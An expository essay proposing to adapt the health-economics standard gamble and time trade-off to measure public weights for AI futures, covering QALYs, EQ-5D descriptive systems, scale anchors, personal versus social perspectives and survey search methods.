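# Standard gamble and time trade-off as a model for measuring public preferences over AI futures

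## Health-state weights and the idea of copying the method for AI futures

The standard gamble and the time trade-off are survey questions that health economists use to measure how good or bad people think a state of health is. In a standard gamble, people say what risk of death they would accept to escape the state. In a time trade-off, they say how many years of life they would give up. Researchers turn the answers into numbers, and agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and elsewhere use numbers like these when deciding which treatments are worth paying for. An interviewer could ask the same questions about an AI future, meaning a described state of society in which advanced AI has changed survival, wealth, work or who is in control.

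### Why health services need a common number

A health service with a limited budget has to choose between treatments with very different benefits. A cancer drug may add a year of life, while a treatment for a skin disease may make every day easier without extending life. If the service counts only lives saved or years gained, the skin treatment scores zero.

Early cost-effectiveness studies counted the lives saved without adjusting for their quality. *The QALY at 50* (Spencer, Rivero-Arias and colleagues, 2022) traces cost-effectiveness analysis to research on weapon systems for the US military in the 1950s. Its first health-related use, in the early 1960s, was on nuclear shelters. Analysts divided the cost of a shelter design by the number of lives it was expected to save and ignored the survivors' quality of life. In a 1968 study of kidney disease, the economist Herbert Klarman did adjust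 for quality, crediting transplant patients with about 25% more quality-adjusted life than patients on dialysis, though he had no data to support that figure.

What Klarman lacked was a health-state weight that came from asking people. A weight is a number for how good a state of health is, with full health at 1 and dead at 0; economists also call it a utility. Multiply the weight of a state by the years a person spends in it and the result is a number of quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. For someone who passes through several states, the products add up:

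$$\text{QALYs} = \sum_i w_i \, t_i$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of state $i$ and $t_i$ is the number of years in it. Ten years at a weight of 0.7 make 7 QALYs. A treatment that lifts the weight to 0.9 for those ten years makes them 9, a gain of 2. A different treatment that gives someone two extra years in full health also gains 2, so the two are now on one scale, and a health service can ask what each costs per QALY. If the first adds £30,000 to the cost of care, that is £15,000 per QALY.

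In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) makes such judgements. Its *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) describes the process. Patients fill in a short questionnaire, the EQ-5D, about their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. A value set, which is a formula estimated from a public survey, then converts their answers into a weight. The choice of formula matters. When NICE had a new UK value set tested on past decisions, the cost per QALY rose by a median of 59% for medicines that treat conditions other than cancer and do not lengthen life.

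The weights come from the general public, which is a contested choice. Krabbe (2013), in *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health*, reports the usual defence that the public pays the taxes, while patients may have grown used to their illness or may skew their answers to attract funding. Krabbe still favours using patients' answers, because healthy people may not be able to imagine a severe state well enough to judge it. This choice does not arise for AI futures, because nobody lives in one yet.

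### The two questions and where they come from

In a standard gamble, the interviewer offers a choice between staying in a state of ill health for certain and taking a gamble that leads to either full health or death. The interviewer looks for the indifference point, the probability of full health at which the person finds the two options equally good. That probability is the weight of the state. *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* (Wiedermann and Frick, 2014) gives an example in which it is 0.8. In the paper's example of a time trade-off, a person finds a life of ten years with frequent headaches as good as a life of seven years without them, so the weight is seven divided by ten, or 0.7.

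The standard gamble rests on expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern put into its modern form in 1944. The idea is that a risky option is worth the average of what its possible outcomes are worth, with likelier outcomes counting for more in the average. As a formula, the expected utility of an act $A$ is

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\, U(o)$$

where $P_A(o)$ is the probability that the act leads to outcome $o$ and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome.

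The formula can also be used in reverse to measure how much someone values an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with someone choosing a holiday who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. To find where Bangkok falls between the other two, we offer them a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and vary the odds until they are indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, and we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, then Bangkok is worth $\tfrac{3}{4}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 0 = \tfrac{3}{4}$. Frank Ramsey had proposed much the same method in 1926.

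The number for Bangkok means something only relative to the two anchors, the outcomes that fix the ends of the scale. Two people who both answer 3/4 may also differ greatly in how much the outcomes matter to them, since one may love Cardiff and the other may find it only the least bad option. Health economists get round this by convention, setting dead at 0 and full health at 1 for everybody. This makes the arithmetic possible but leaves open whether the difference between death and full health is as large for one person as for another.

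The time trade-off is newer than the standard gamble. George Torrance devised it for a study commissioned by the Ontario Department of Health, which also became his doctoral thesis. In *A generalized cost-effectiveness model for the evaluation of health programs*, Torrance (1970) objected that existing cost-effectiveness studies measured benefit in units specific to each programme, so programmes could not be compared. He proposed an index with dead at 0 and healthy at 1, and tested both the standard gamble and the time trade-off as ways to place health states on it, interviewing eleven general practitioners about five states. The two methods gave equivalent results, and the time trade-off was significantly easier to administer. Torrance, Thomas and Sackett presented both methods in a 1972 paper. Sol Fanshel and James Bush, working in New York separately from Torrance, had also proposed trading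 well-being against length of life in 1970.

Eleven doctors are too few to establish that the two questions agree in general. The questions also rest on different assumptions. Krabbe notes that people systematically violate the expected utility theory behind the standard gamble, partly because they find probabilities hard to handle. The time trade-off avoids probabilities, but it assumes that a state's weight doesn't depend on how long the state lasts.

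### Ordinal data, cardinal data and value learning

Value learning means having an AI system infer what people want from their choices, ratings or statements. Most commonly, people pick the better of two answers from a language model, and the developer trains the model to give answers like the ones they pick. These picks are ordinal data, which show which option a person prefers. The weights from a standard gamble or a time trade-off are cardinal data, which also show how much more the person prefers it.

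The difference matters as soon as there is risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when there is a 60% chance of rain. The best outcome is staying dry with free hands, followed by staying dry with the umbrella, then getting wet. If these outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. If the utilities are 8, 4 and 2, leaving it at home is better, 4.4 against 4. Both sets of utilities rank the outcomes the same way, so the ranking alone cannot settle what the walker should do.

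Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove a related result for language models in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. They show that no training method using only ordinal comparisons can always find the model that people would most prefer. In their example, one model fixes a dangerous error in a medical answer, and another improves the spelling and style of two other answers. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, but if the medical fix is worth 100 and each of the other improvements is worth 0.2, the first model is better.

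How often people choose one answer over another is an unreliable measure of how strongly they prefer it. Developers commonly infer strength from frequency using a statistical model called Bradley-Terry, on the assumption that people agree more often about big differences than about small ones. But nearly everyone would choose a correctly spelled answer over the same answer with an obvious mistake, and sound medical advice over dangerous advice. The frequency is close to 100% in both cases, though the stakes are very different. Whitfill and Slocum point out that real datasets usually contain only one comparison for each pair of answers, so there is no frequency to observe.

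Their solution is to ask raters how much they would pay for the better answer. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements, and raters reported that each item took roughly 6 to 10% longer than a plain choice. So collecting cardinal data need not take much longer, at least for chatbot answers. But money looks like a poor unit for AI futures. It would be useless after human extinction, and in a society where AI does most of the work, a pound may not have the value it has now. Health economists already use risk and time, which keep their meaning better.

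### The proposal

The proposal, then, is to ask the public about AI futures in the way that Torrance asked doctors about illness. Take extinction as 0 and the best future on the list as 1. Describe a future in between, say one where everyone is comfortable but few people have work, and call it F. Then ask what risk of extinction a person would accept for the chance of swapping F for the best future. Someone who is indifferent at 5% has said that F is worth

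$$0.95 \cdot 1 + 0.05 \cdot 0 = 0.95$$

The person would accept up to a 5% risk of extinction to avoid this future. If the same person would accept up to 20% to avoid a future in which a handful of companies control the government, that future gets a weight of 0.80 and is four times as far below the best future as the first. An ordinary poll would show only that the person likes the second future less. A time trade-off would measure the same preference by asking how many years of the best future are as good as, for example, fifty years of F.

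Such numbers could go straight into the expected utility formula. For the person above, a plan that replaces F with the best future is good if it adds 3% to the risk of extinction and bad if it adds 8%. An AI system or a government that knew only how this person ranked the three outcomes could not tell these cases apart. The analogy with medicine is loose because a patient in a standard gamble risks their own life, while a respondent here risks everyone's.

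### What exists so far

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full valuation study of AI futures, one that describes a set of futures, asks a representative sample trade-off questions about them and estimates a weight for each. There are many polls, but their answers are typically ordinal. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. In Australia, 64% of people think the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, up from 52% in 2024, according to the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026). That figure counts someone who thinks the risks are slightly larger than the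 benefits the same as someone who thinks they are ruinous.

The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) reports that 94% of 933 Australians expect AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about 1 in 30 million per flight. That is a demanding standard, but respondents did not have to give anything up for it, and an indifference point requires a trade-off.

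The nearest thing to a standard gamble is a web page, *should we build asi*, where visitors vote yes or no on building artificial superintelligence. The stated odds are 90% for a utopia without disease or poverty and 10% for human extinction. If extinction is valued at 0 and the utopia at 1, a consistent voter who says yes values a world without superintelligence at 0.9 or less, and one who says no values it at 0.9 or more. Each vote therefore gives only one bound. To get a weight, an interviewer would have to vary the 10% risk until the voter found yes and no equally good, and would need a proper sample, since visitors to a web page are self-selected.

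*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) instead uses an economic model to calculate what chance of immediate extinction a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for the faster growth that transformative AI would bring. The result depends heavily on $\theta$, the parameter for risk aversion. In one case with $\theta = 1.5$, the planner accepts no more than about 0.0028%, or 1 in 36,000, and at $\theta = 2$ the planner accepts almost no risk. At 0.7 or 1 the planner accepts far more, because the benefit from extra consumption can then grow without limit, and enough growth can make up for a large risk. The model does not show which $\theta$ describes the public. A standard gamble would use the risk that people say they would take to infer how much they value the future on offer.

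### The steps of a valuation study

Anyone who wanted to run the missing study would have to do roughly the following, in this order:

1. Describe the futures in a fixed format, as the EQ-5D does for health with its five dimensions, and choose the two outcomes that anchor the scale.
2. Put the standard gamble or the time trade-off to respondents and find each person's indifference point.
3. Allow for futures that some people think worse than death or extinction, which need weights below 0.
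4. Correct the answers for known biases, such as the habit of overrating small probabilities, and check whether they survive a change of wording.
5. Judge how far to trust people's opinions of circumstances that no one has experienced.
6. Combine the individual answers into one value set for the public.
7. Build the value set into an AI system that is supposed to act on what people want.

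## Describing the futures and fixing the ends of the scale

People need to know what a state of health is like before they can say what risk they would take to escape it. The EQ-5D-5L, the five-level version of the questionnaire that NICE uses, describes a state in five short lines, one for each dimension from mobility to anxiety or depression. Each dimension has five levels, from no problems to extreme problems or being unable to do the activity. The levels form a five-digit code, as Cheng and Li (2026) explain in *Contemporary EQ-5D-5L reference values for adults in Scotland*. Someone with moderate pain, slight anxiety and no other problems is in state 11132. Full health is 11111, the worst state is 55555, and there are $5^5 = 3{,}125$ possible states.

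Health economists call such a fixed list a descriptive system. It keeps descriptions short enough to read out, and it makes answers comparable, because a respondent in Glasgow and one in Singapore judge the same 11132. It also gives researchers weights for states they never asked about. For the new UK value set, Rowen, Mukuria, Nathan and colleagues (2026), in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, held 1,200 interviews covering 102 states, about 3% of the total, and estimated the rest with a statistical model. In its simplest form, such a model starts at 1 and takes off a fixed amount for each problem:

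$$w(x) = 1 - \sum_{d=1}^{5} L_d(x_d)$$

Here $x_d$ is the level on dimension $d$, and $L_d(x_d)$ is the loss at that level, which is zero at level 1. Four losses for each of five dimensions make 20 numbers, which are enough to value all 3,125 states. *Valuing health-related quality of life* (2018) reports an earlier value set for England, based on a 20-parameter model and answers from 996 people. It gives state 11211 (slight problems with usual activities and no other problems) a weight of 0.950, so the loss for that problem is 0.050. The formula subtracts the same 0.050 for someone who is also in severe pain.

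### A trial list for AI futures

A list for AI futures should cover what people care about, and recent surveys give some idea of what that is. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its chatbot, Claude, interview 80,508 Claude users about their hopes and fears. According to *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 22.3% worried about jobs and the economy, 21.9% about losing human autonomy, 13.1% about surveillance, and 6.7% about existential risk, which includes human extinction. These people had all chosen to use Claude, so Anthropic's survey of 51,993 Americans is a better guide to the public. *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that 64% worried about job loss and 48% put curing diseases among their top three hopes. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used.

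How often people mention a worry is a poor guide to how much it matters to them, since someone who fears extinction may think it matters more than everything else on the list. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to measuring a trade-off. They asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of imaginary AI regulations. The regulations put either safety or innovation first, left oversight to either governments or companies, and were either national or international. Respondents chose regulations that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, about four times the gap on either of the other two features. But these features describe rules and give little information about the society the rules would produce. Lundgren and Tallberg also stopped at three dimensions to keep the comparison manageable,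 which is a reason to avoid describing AI futures with a long list of dimensions.

Here is a trial list with five dimensions at three levels each, which makes $3^5 = 243$ futures.

| Dimension | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | No AI disaster kills large numbers of people | AI disasters kill one person in a thousand | AI disasters kill one person in ten |
| Material living standards | Average income is five times today's | Average income is the same as today's | Average income is half of today's |
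| Human control over major decisions | Elected governments make them | A few AI companies make them | AI systems make them, and nobody can overrule them |
| How gains are shared | Everyone gets a similar share | Everyone gains, but the owners of AI gain far more | Nearly all gains go to the owners of AI |
| Freedom in daily life | People live as they choose, and nobody monitors them | AI systems monitor people but rarely interfere | AI systems monitor people and punish disobedience |

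The last dimension may matter about as much as health. *Comparing patients' and other stakeholders' preferences for outcomes of integrated care* cites an Australian study that mixed health and well-being outcomes in one survey. Control over one's daily life ranked fourth, after pain, mobility, and anxiety or depression.

The wording is concrete because people use the same word for different things. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 written answers about how a chatbot should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some people meant sourced claims, others expert consensus, and others unpopular views. People would probably interpret "human control" differently too if the list did not say who decides.

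The table omits extinction because if the survival dimension had a level at which everyone is dead, the list would include futures in which humanity is extinct, rich and free. In *Drop Dead*, Sampson, Parkin and Devlin (2020) describe the same problem with death in health economics. A dead person's EQ-5D-5L code would be 55511, which means unable to do anything but free of pain and anxiety, and value sets often give this state a weight above zero. Being dead is therefore treated as a separate outcome outside the descriptive system, and extinction can be treated the same way.

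A worse gap in the list is that no line mentions work. The future called F earlier, in which everyone is comfortable but few people have work, therefore comes out as 11111, the best future on the list. Respondents would have to guess whether people still have jobs, and their guesses would affect their answers. In *Sick but satisfied*, Dolan, Kavetsos and Tsuchiya (2013) asked people to choose between a longer life in poor health and a shorter one in full health. Respondents were more likely to choose the shorter life when the description added that the person in poor health had low satisfaction with life, and less likely when it added high satisfaction. Since job loss is the most common fear among Americans, a real study should probably give work a line of its own.

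### Whether the dimensions can be valued one at a time

Some combinations of levels make little sense. If average income halves, there are no gains to share, so the fourth line does not apply. Merging living standards and sharing into one line, such as the income of the poorest tenth, would fix this and make room for a line about work.

Odd combinations occur in health too. *Improving valuation sampling of EQ-5D health states* proposes that researchers ask only about states that the public can imagine some cause for. In *Measurement properties of the EQ-5D-5L compared to the EQ-5D-3L*, 3,919 people, most of them patients, reported only 683 of the 3,125 possible states. Researchers can leave out strange health states because they know which states patients report, but nobody has such data on AI futures. A respondent who reads that elected governments make all major decisions while AI systems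 punish disobedience may decide that the elections are fake, and then value a different future from the one on the card.

Even for sensible combinations, the formula can be wrong if one loss makes another worse. Suppose a person gives 0.8 to 11113, where AI systems punish disobedience, and 0.8 to 11311, where nobody can overrule the AI systems. The formula then predicts 0.6 for 11313, which has both problems. But the person might give it 0.2, because voters can hope to get their freedom back only while governments are still in charge.

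A pilot study could ask people to value 11113, 11311 and 11313 and check whether the loss for the third equals the sum of the losses for the first two. If it doesn't, the formula needs an extra term for that pair of dimensions. Five dimensions make ten pairs, so a full check would need many more interviews. Control is the dimension most likely to interact with the others, because it determines whether people can repair them.

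### Whether people agree on the best future

People nearly agree on what full health means. Almost everyone prefers less pain to more, so almost everyone puts 11111, the state with no problems on any dimension, at the top. Many people also know what this state is like, since 20.7% of Scottish adults in Cheng and Li's data reported being in it.

People want different things from AI. Among the Claude users, 18.8% mainly wanted AI to make them better at their work and free them for its more meaningful parts, while 11.1% mainly wanted more time away from work and chores. Of the respondents in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's study who mentioned human-like behaviour in a chatbot, 57% wanted it and 33% rejected it. A feature like that can't be a dimension of this kind, because people wouldn't all agree on which level is best.

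The control dimension could have the same problem. Someone who trusts AI systems more than politicians would rank 11311 above 11111, so 11311 would need a weight above 1. Interviewers could let respondents name their own best future, but then a weight of 0.9 would mean something different for each respondent. It seems better to keep 11111 as the top for everyone, ask respondents whether they agree with the order of the levels, and report how many don't.

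Wealth also makes the top of the scale hard to fix because, unlike health, it has no natural maximum. The table stops at five times today's income, but it could have stopped at fifty times. If the future with fifty times today's income were worth 1.25 on the old scale, resetting its value to 1 would cut every other weight by a fifth.

### What should count as zero

Sampson and colleagues argue that any two points can fix the scale, and that health economists put dead at 0 only because early researchers found it convenient. They would prefer another lower anchor, perhaps the state 55555 or unconsciousness. They suggest that a good lower anchor is easy to understand and bad enough that most states lie above it. For AI futures, the obvious candidates are extinction, the respondent's own death and the world as it is now.

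The choice affects every weight. Take the person from the first section, who gave F a weight of 0.95 and company control of the government 0.80. Suppose this person would also accept a 10% risk of extinction to swap the present for the best future. With extinction at 0, the present has a weight of 0.90. To make the present the new zero while keeping the best future at 1, we convert each old weight $w$ with

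$$w' = \frac{w - 0.90}{1 - 0.90}$$

| Future | Weight with extinction at 0 | Weight with the present at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Best future | 1 | 1 |
| F (comfortable, little work) | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| The present | 0.90 | 0 |
| Company control | 0.80 | −1 |
| Extinction | 0 | −9 |

The person's preferences have not changed. On the new scale, a gamble with a 95% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction is worth $0.95 \cdot 1 + 0.05 \cdot (-9) = 0.5$, which again equals the weight of F. Company control is still four times as far below the best future as F is.

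Moving 0 from extinction to the present can change which future ranks higher once we average over people. Suppose a second person, with extinction at 0, gives the present 0.80, F 0.70 and company control 0.90. The averages for the two people are 0.825 for F and 0.85 for company control, so company control ranks higher. With the present at 0, the averages are 0 for F and −0.25 for company control, so F ranks higher. The new zero stretches the first person's scale tenfold and the second's only fivefold, which gives more influence to the person who is happier with the present. *What if 0 is not equal to 0?* addresses the same problem in health and proposes comparing people by their largest health gains. Every choice of anchor requires a judgement about whose differences count for more.

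Changing the anchor may also shift people's answers beyond what the formula predicts. Sampson and colleagues describe a 1983 study in which values rose when other health states replaced dead as the anchor, and a later pilot in which removing dead lowered them. Because these results conflict, researchers could not safely assume that people who answered on one scale would have given matching answers on another.

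Roudijk, Donders and Stalmeier argue that zero has to be dead, according to a summary by Radboudumc (2018), a Dutch university medical centre. A state with a weight of 0 adds no QALYs, however long it lasts. They therefore argue that people must not care how long they spend in the zero state, and that only dead fits that description. Sampson and colleagues reply that health services need only the gain in QALYs from a treatment, and that dead people produce no QALYs on any scale because they live no years.

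The reply's arithmetic is right, but moving zero still changes which treatments look best. In the new UK value set, 55555 has a weight of −0.567. If we make that state the new zero and still give dead people no QALYs, a state with a weight of 0.5 rises to about 0.68. On the usual scale, curing someone in this second state for ten years gains 5 QALYs, and so does keeping someone alive in it for ten extra years. On the new scale, the cure gains 3.2 and the extra years gain 6.8, though nobody's preferences have changed.

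For AI futures, the equivalent mistake would distort the weights' main result, which is how much extinction risk people would accept for a better future. Respondents therefore have to value extinction directly, whichever state is set to 0. If extinction is set to 0, one minus a future's weight is the extinction risk a person would accept. The present would be an easier zero point to picture, but many of the futures people fear would fall below it, and it will have changed by the next survey.

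Using extinction as the bottom of the scale may push ordinary futures close together near the top. To distinguish a weight of 0.98 from 0.97, people must distinguish a 2% risk of extinction from a 3% risk, which few can do reliably. Interviewers could instead ask people to value each future on a shorter scale from 33333, the worst on the list, to 11111, the best, and then ask one more question to place 33333 between extinction and 11111. If a future scores $v$ on the shorter scale and 33333 has a weight of $k$ on the full scale, the future's weight is $k + (1-k)v$. With $v = 0.9$ and $k = 0.5$, that is 0.95. For people who think 33333 is worse than extinction, $k$ would have to be negative.

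### Answering for oneself or for society

Most health valuation studies ask people to imagine being in a health state themselves. Dolan, Olsen and colleagues (2002), in *An inquiry into the different perspectives that can be used*, distinguished six perspectives that a survey could ask respondents to take. Tsuchiya and Watson (2017), in *Re-Thinking 'The Different Perspectives That can be Used When Eliciting Preferences'*, extended this to 23 by asking who uses a treatment, who pays for it, who judges its value and what kind of risk is involved. In an ordinary time trade-off, respondents imagine being ill, give up years of their own life and judge whether the exchange is worthwhile. For a social perspective, an interviewer might instead ask them to imagine being an official who decides on behalf of the population.

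It matters whether people face a risk independently or all together. Tsuchiya and Watson give the example of 1,000 people who each have a 5% chance of future illness. If the risks are independent, about 50 people fall ill. If there is a 5% chance that everyone falls ill together, either nobody falls ill or all 1,000 do. The expected number is 50 in both cases, but someone deciding for the whole group may see the two cases very differently. Tsuchiya and Watson think that respondents are most likely to assume independent risks, so an interviewer who means extinction has to say that everyone would die together.

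One's own death can't stand in for extinction as the zero of the scale. An eighty-year-old who thinks only of themselves might see little difference between a 5% risk of dying and a 5% risk of extinction. But a parent might accept a 5% risk of dying to give their children a better future, and refuse a 5% risk of extinction because it would kill the children too. If the survey used own death as the zero, the parent's answer would be misread as accepting a risk of extinction that they reject.

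To see how far personal and social answers differ, Wickramasekera, Ta, Field and colleagues (2025), in *Using discrete choice experiments (DCEs) to compare social and personal preferences*, gave identical choices to two samples of the UK public. One sample, of 1,020 people, answered for themselves, and the other, of 3,009, answered for society. The two samples valued physical and mental health, loneliness and neighbourhood safety similarly, but employment and housing differently. People answering for themselves preferred being retired to being an unpaid carer, while those answering for society had the opposite preference.

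AI futures mostly involve things like income, work and power, which seem more like employment than pain, so the gap between personal and social answers could be larger than it is in health. If the weights are to guide decisions that bind everyone, the social question with extinction at 0 seems the better main version. Researchers could put the personal question, with the respondent's own death at 0, to a separate sample and publish both sets of answers.

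## Asking with a standard gamble

A standard gamble is a single choice that an interviewer repeats with different odds. *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures* (Robinson, Breckons and colleagues, 2025) put this choice to 302 members of the UK public to find weights for the seizures that brain tumours can cause. In the main version, the certain option was ten years in a described state of ill health, followed by death. The gamble offered some chance of ten years in perfect health, also followed by death, and otherwise a painless death within a week. Because a person who wins the gamble also lives ten years, they can gain only better health, not a longer life.

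### Finding the indifference point

Few people know their indifference point in advance, and some struggle with the idea of indifference. Oliver (2003), in *The Internal Consistency of the Standard Gamble*, noticed this when piloting a survey and instead asked people for the lowest chance of success at which they would take the gamble. More often, interviewers narrow down the indifference point with a series of yes-or-no questions.

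The quickest way to find the highest risk someone will accept is bisection, where each question halves the remaining range. Suppose someone would accept a risk of death of up to 11%. They refuse the gamble at 50%, 25% and 12.5%, then accept it at 6.25%. These four answers place their limit between 6.25% and 12.5%, and three more would narrow the range to less than one percentage point.

Another search, called ping-pong, alternates between high and low offers. The interviewers in *Transhiatal vs extended transthoracic resection in oesophageal carcinoma* began with a 100% chance of perfect health, then offered a 0% chance. Those two questions have obvious answers, so they also show whether the patient has understood the task. Some people find the alternation hard to follow, so *A pilot Internet "Value of Health" Panel* raised the chance of a good outcome step by step. Its software also blocked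 illogical answers, such as accepting a gamble and then refusing it at better odds.

Robinson and colleagues showed all the odds at once, in a list that ran from a 100% risk of death to 0% in steps of ten percentage points. Respondents marked the option they preferred in each row. This format suits an online survey, though the researchers warn that a list may draw people towards its middle.

Pictures help respondents understand the probabilities. In *Cognitive impairment and preferences for current health*, a computer displayed 100 faces and blackened one for each percentage point of the risk of death. In *Valuing health states*, Dolan, Gudex and colleagues compared interviews that used specially designed boards with booklets that people filled in alone, and found that the booklets might be open to framing effects. The task is demanding even with good aids. In Robinson and colleagues' study,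 97% of respondents reported understanding it at least partially, but 56% found it difficult or a little difficult.

### Why the weight equals the probability

As in the holiday example, if someone who follows expected utility theory is indifferent between the state and a gamble with a chance $p$ of full health and $1-p$ of death, the state is worth $p \cdot 1 + (1-p) \cdot 0 = p$. The risk of death, $r = 1 - p$, is often easier to think about, and the state's weight is then $1 - r$.

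Robinson and colleagues' lowest weight was 0.337, for a life with at least one seizure a week in which the person loses awareness. So the average respondent would accept about a 66% risk of dying within a week to be rid of these seizures. Individual answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.331.

The derivation fails if people do not weigh outcomes by their stated probabilities. Someone who overrates small risks, or gives losses extra weight, will demand a higher $p$ even if the state seems no better to them. This gamble also can't produce a weight below 0, so a person who would rather be dead than in the state needs a different one.

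### Chained gambles for mild states

Hardly anyone would risk death to avoid a single day of illness. If an interviewer asks whether they would, most answers will be at or near 1, and the survey will not distinguish a bad day from a mildly annoying one. A chained gamble avoids this by replacing death with a bad but survivable state of health.

Robinson and colleagues used one for seizures that last a day. They chose the EQ-5D state 45433 as the substitute, because it is worse than any of the seizures but better than death. An ordinary gamble against death gave this state a mean weight of 0.318. Respondents then chose between a day with a seizure and a gamble on a day in perfect health, with a day in state 45433 as the bad outcome. If $h$ is the weight of the substitute state and $p$ is the chance of perfect health at indifference, the weight of the seizure is

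$$w = p + (1-p)\,h$$

Someone who values the substitute at 0.318 and would accept a 20% risk of it values the seizure at $0.8 + 0.2 \cdot 0.318 \approx 0.86$. Mean values ranged from 0.607 for a seizure in which the person stays aware to 0.522 for one with convulsions. *A survey of population-based utility scores for cervical cancer prevention* used the same two steps for nine temporary states, with early-stage cervical cancer in place of death.

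Chained and direct questions would give the same weight if people followed expected utility theory. For example, someone who values a state at 0.9 against death should be indifferent at an 80% chance of full health when we replace death with a state they value at 0.5, since $0.8 + 0.2 \cdot 0.5 = 0.9$. Oliver tested this on 30 students and graduates, using lengths of life in place of states of health. The bad outcome was death in some gambles and 10 or 20 years of life in others. Replacing death with a milder outcome raised the weights significantly in three of four comparisons. The sample was small, but Oliver cites several earlier studies with the same pattern. People seem to be more cautious about the milder bad outcome than their other answers imply, so chained weights are likely to be higher than direct ones.

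### Gambles over whole lives

An AI future would change far more than people's health, so a study of whole lives is a closer precedent. *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment* (Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues, 2026) used short descriptions of five imaginary lives, covering career, relationships and fitness. Respondents typically rated them 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 out of 10 for life satisfaction. Death was the sixth and lowest outcome. The researchers recruited 300 people in the UK through the online survey platform Prolific, with quotas for age, sex and political party, and 297 gave usable responses.

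Each person faced the gambles in two forms. In the personal form, a medical treatment could make their own life better or worse. In the social form, they took the role of policymakers and chose between a policy that gave everyone the same life and one that made some people better off and others worse off. The instructions included a reminder that the policy would affect them too, though they didn't yet know how.

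The search began with a 1 in 2 chance of the worse outcome. Each time the respondent refused, the chance fell, first to 1 in 5, then 1 in 10, then 1 in 100, and so on down to 1 in a million. The survey explained these risks with comparisons, such as the 1 in 100 chance that a British adult aged 20 to 49 will die within ten years. The researchers placed the indifference point midway, on a logarithmic scale, between the last risk a person refused and the one they accepted.

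The lowest gamble offered a life rated 2 for certain, or a life rated 4 with some risk of death. Cooper and colleagues report the results as $\lambda$, the ratio of the loss to the gain at the indifference point. Since $\lambda = (1-r)/r$, where $r$ is the risk of the worse outcome, we can convert it into a risk. The median was 2.2 in the personal form and 30.6 in the social form. So the median respondent would accept about a 32% risk of their own death for the better life, but would accept a policy with the same benefit only if it killed no more than about 3% of people. These figures are rough because the steps between the odds are wide. The 3% could be anything from 1% to 10%.

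The middle half of the social answers to this gamble also spanned a hundredfold range, from about 0.3% to 32%. Political views did not explain the differences in answers to the social questions.

About 17% of participants left at least one of the main gambles undecided. Some said they lacked context, found it hard to decide for others, or disliked questions about death. In the social form, some people refused every gamble involving death, even at a risk of 1 in a million.

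A selfish person who is equally likely to be anyone in the population should give the same answer in both forms, because a policy that kills 3% of people gives each person a 3% risk of death. Yet excluding the gambles with death, 73% of respondents were more cautious for society than for themselves. Cooper and colleagues suggest that people may have learned to be careful with other people's lives or wanted to look responsible to an imagined public.

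### From one vote to a weight

The online vote on building superintelligence, with a 90% chance of utopia and a 10% chance of extinction, is a single round of a standard gamble. A no vote shows only that the voter gives a world without superintelligence a weight of at least 0.90. One no voter may put it at 0.91 and accept a risk of up to 9%, while another may put it at 0.999999 and accept no more than 1 in a million, but the vote counts them equally. Under its majority rule, the overall result shows only whether at least half of the voters would accept a 10% risk.

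Asking the same people again at other odds would give each of them a narrower range. To spare respondents a long series of questions, a survey could instead ask each person one question and show different odds to different random groups. Suppose 60% vote yes at a 1% risk of extinction, 40% at 5% and 25% at 10%. The median person's limit is then between 1% and 5%. This method would show how the limits are spread across the public, but it wouldn't give a weight for any individual.

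Once there is a weight, it can settle choices that the respondent never saw. Suppose someone would accept up to a 5% risk of extinction to swap future A for the best future, so that A has a weight of 0.95. A government is considering two plans:

| Plan | Possible outcomes | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| X | 97% future A, 3% extinction | $0.97 \cdot 0.95 + 0.03 \cdot 0 \approx 0.92$ |
| Y | 90% best future, 10% extinction | $0.90 \cdot 1 + 0.10 \cdot 0 = 0.90$ |

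Plan X is better for this person, even though it can't lead to the best future. Plan Y would be better if the weight of A were below about 0.928, so the survey has to be precise enough to distinguish people who would accept a 5% risk from people who would accept an 8% risk.

### When the answers are small risks

Robinson and colleagues' list could not make that distinction, because its rows are ten percentage points apart. Someone who refuses a 10% risk of extinction and accepts 0% could give A any weight from 0.90 to 1, so plan X could score anything from 0.87 to 0.97. Cooper and colleagues' steps are much finer at low risks, but they jump from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, so they do not settle the choice between X and Y either. A survey about AI would need extra steps in that gap, such as 7%, 5%, 3% and 2%. A refusal at 7% would be enough to favour plan X, because it puts A's weight at 0.93 or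 higher.

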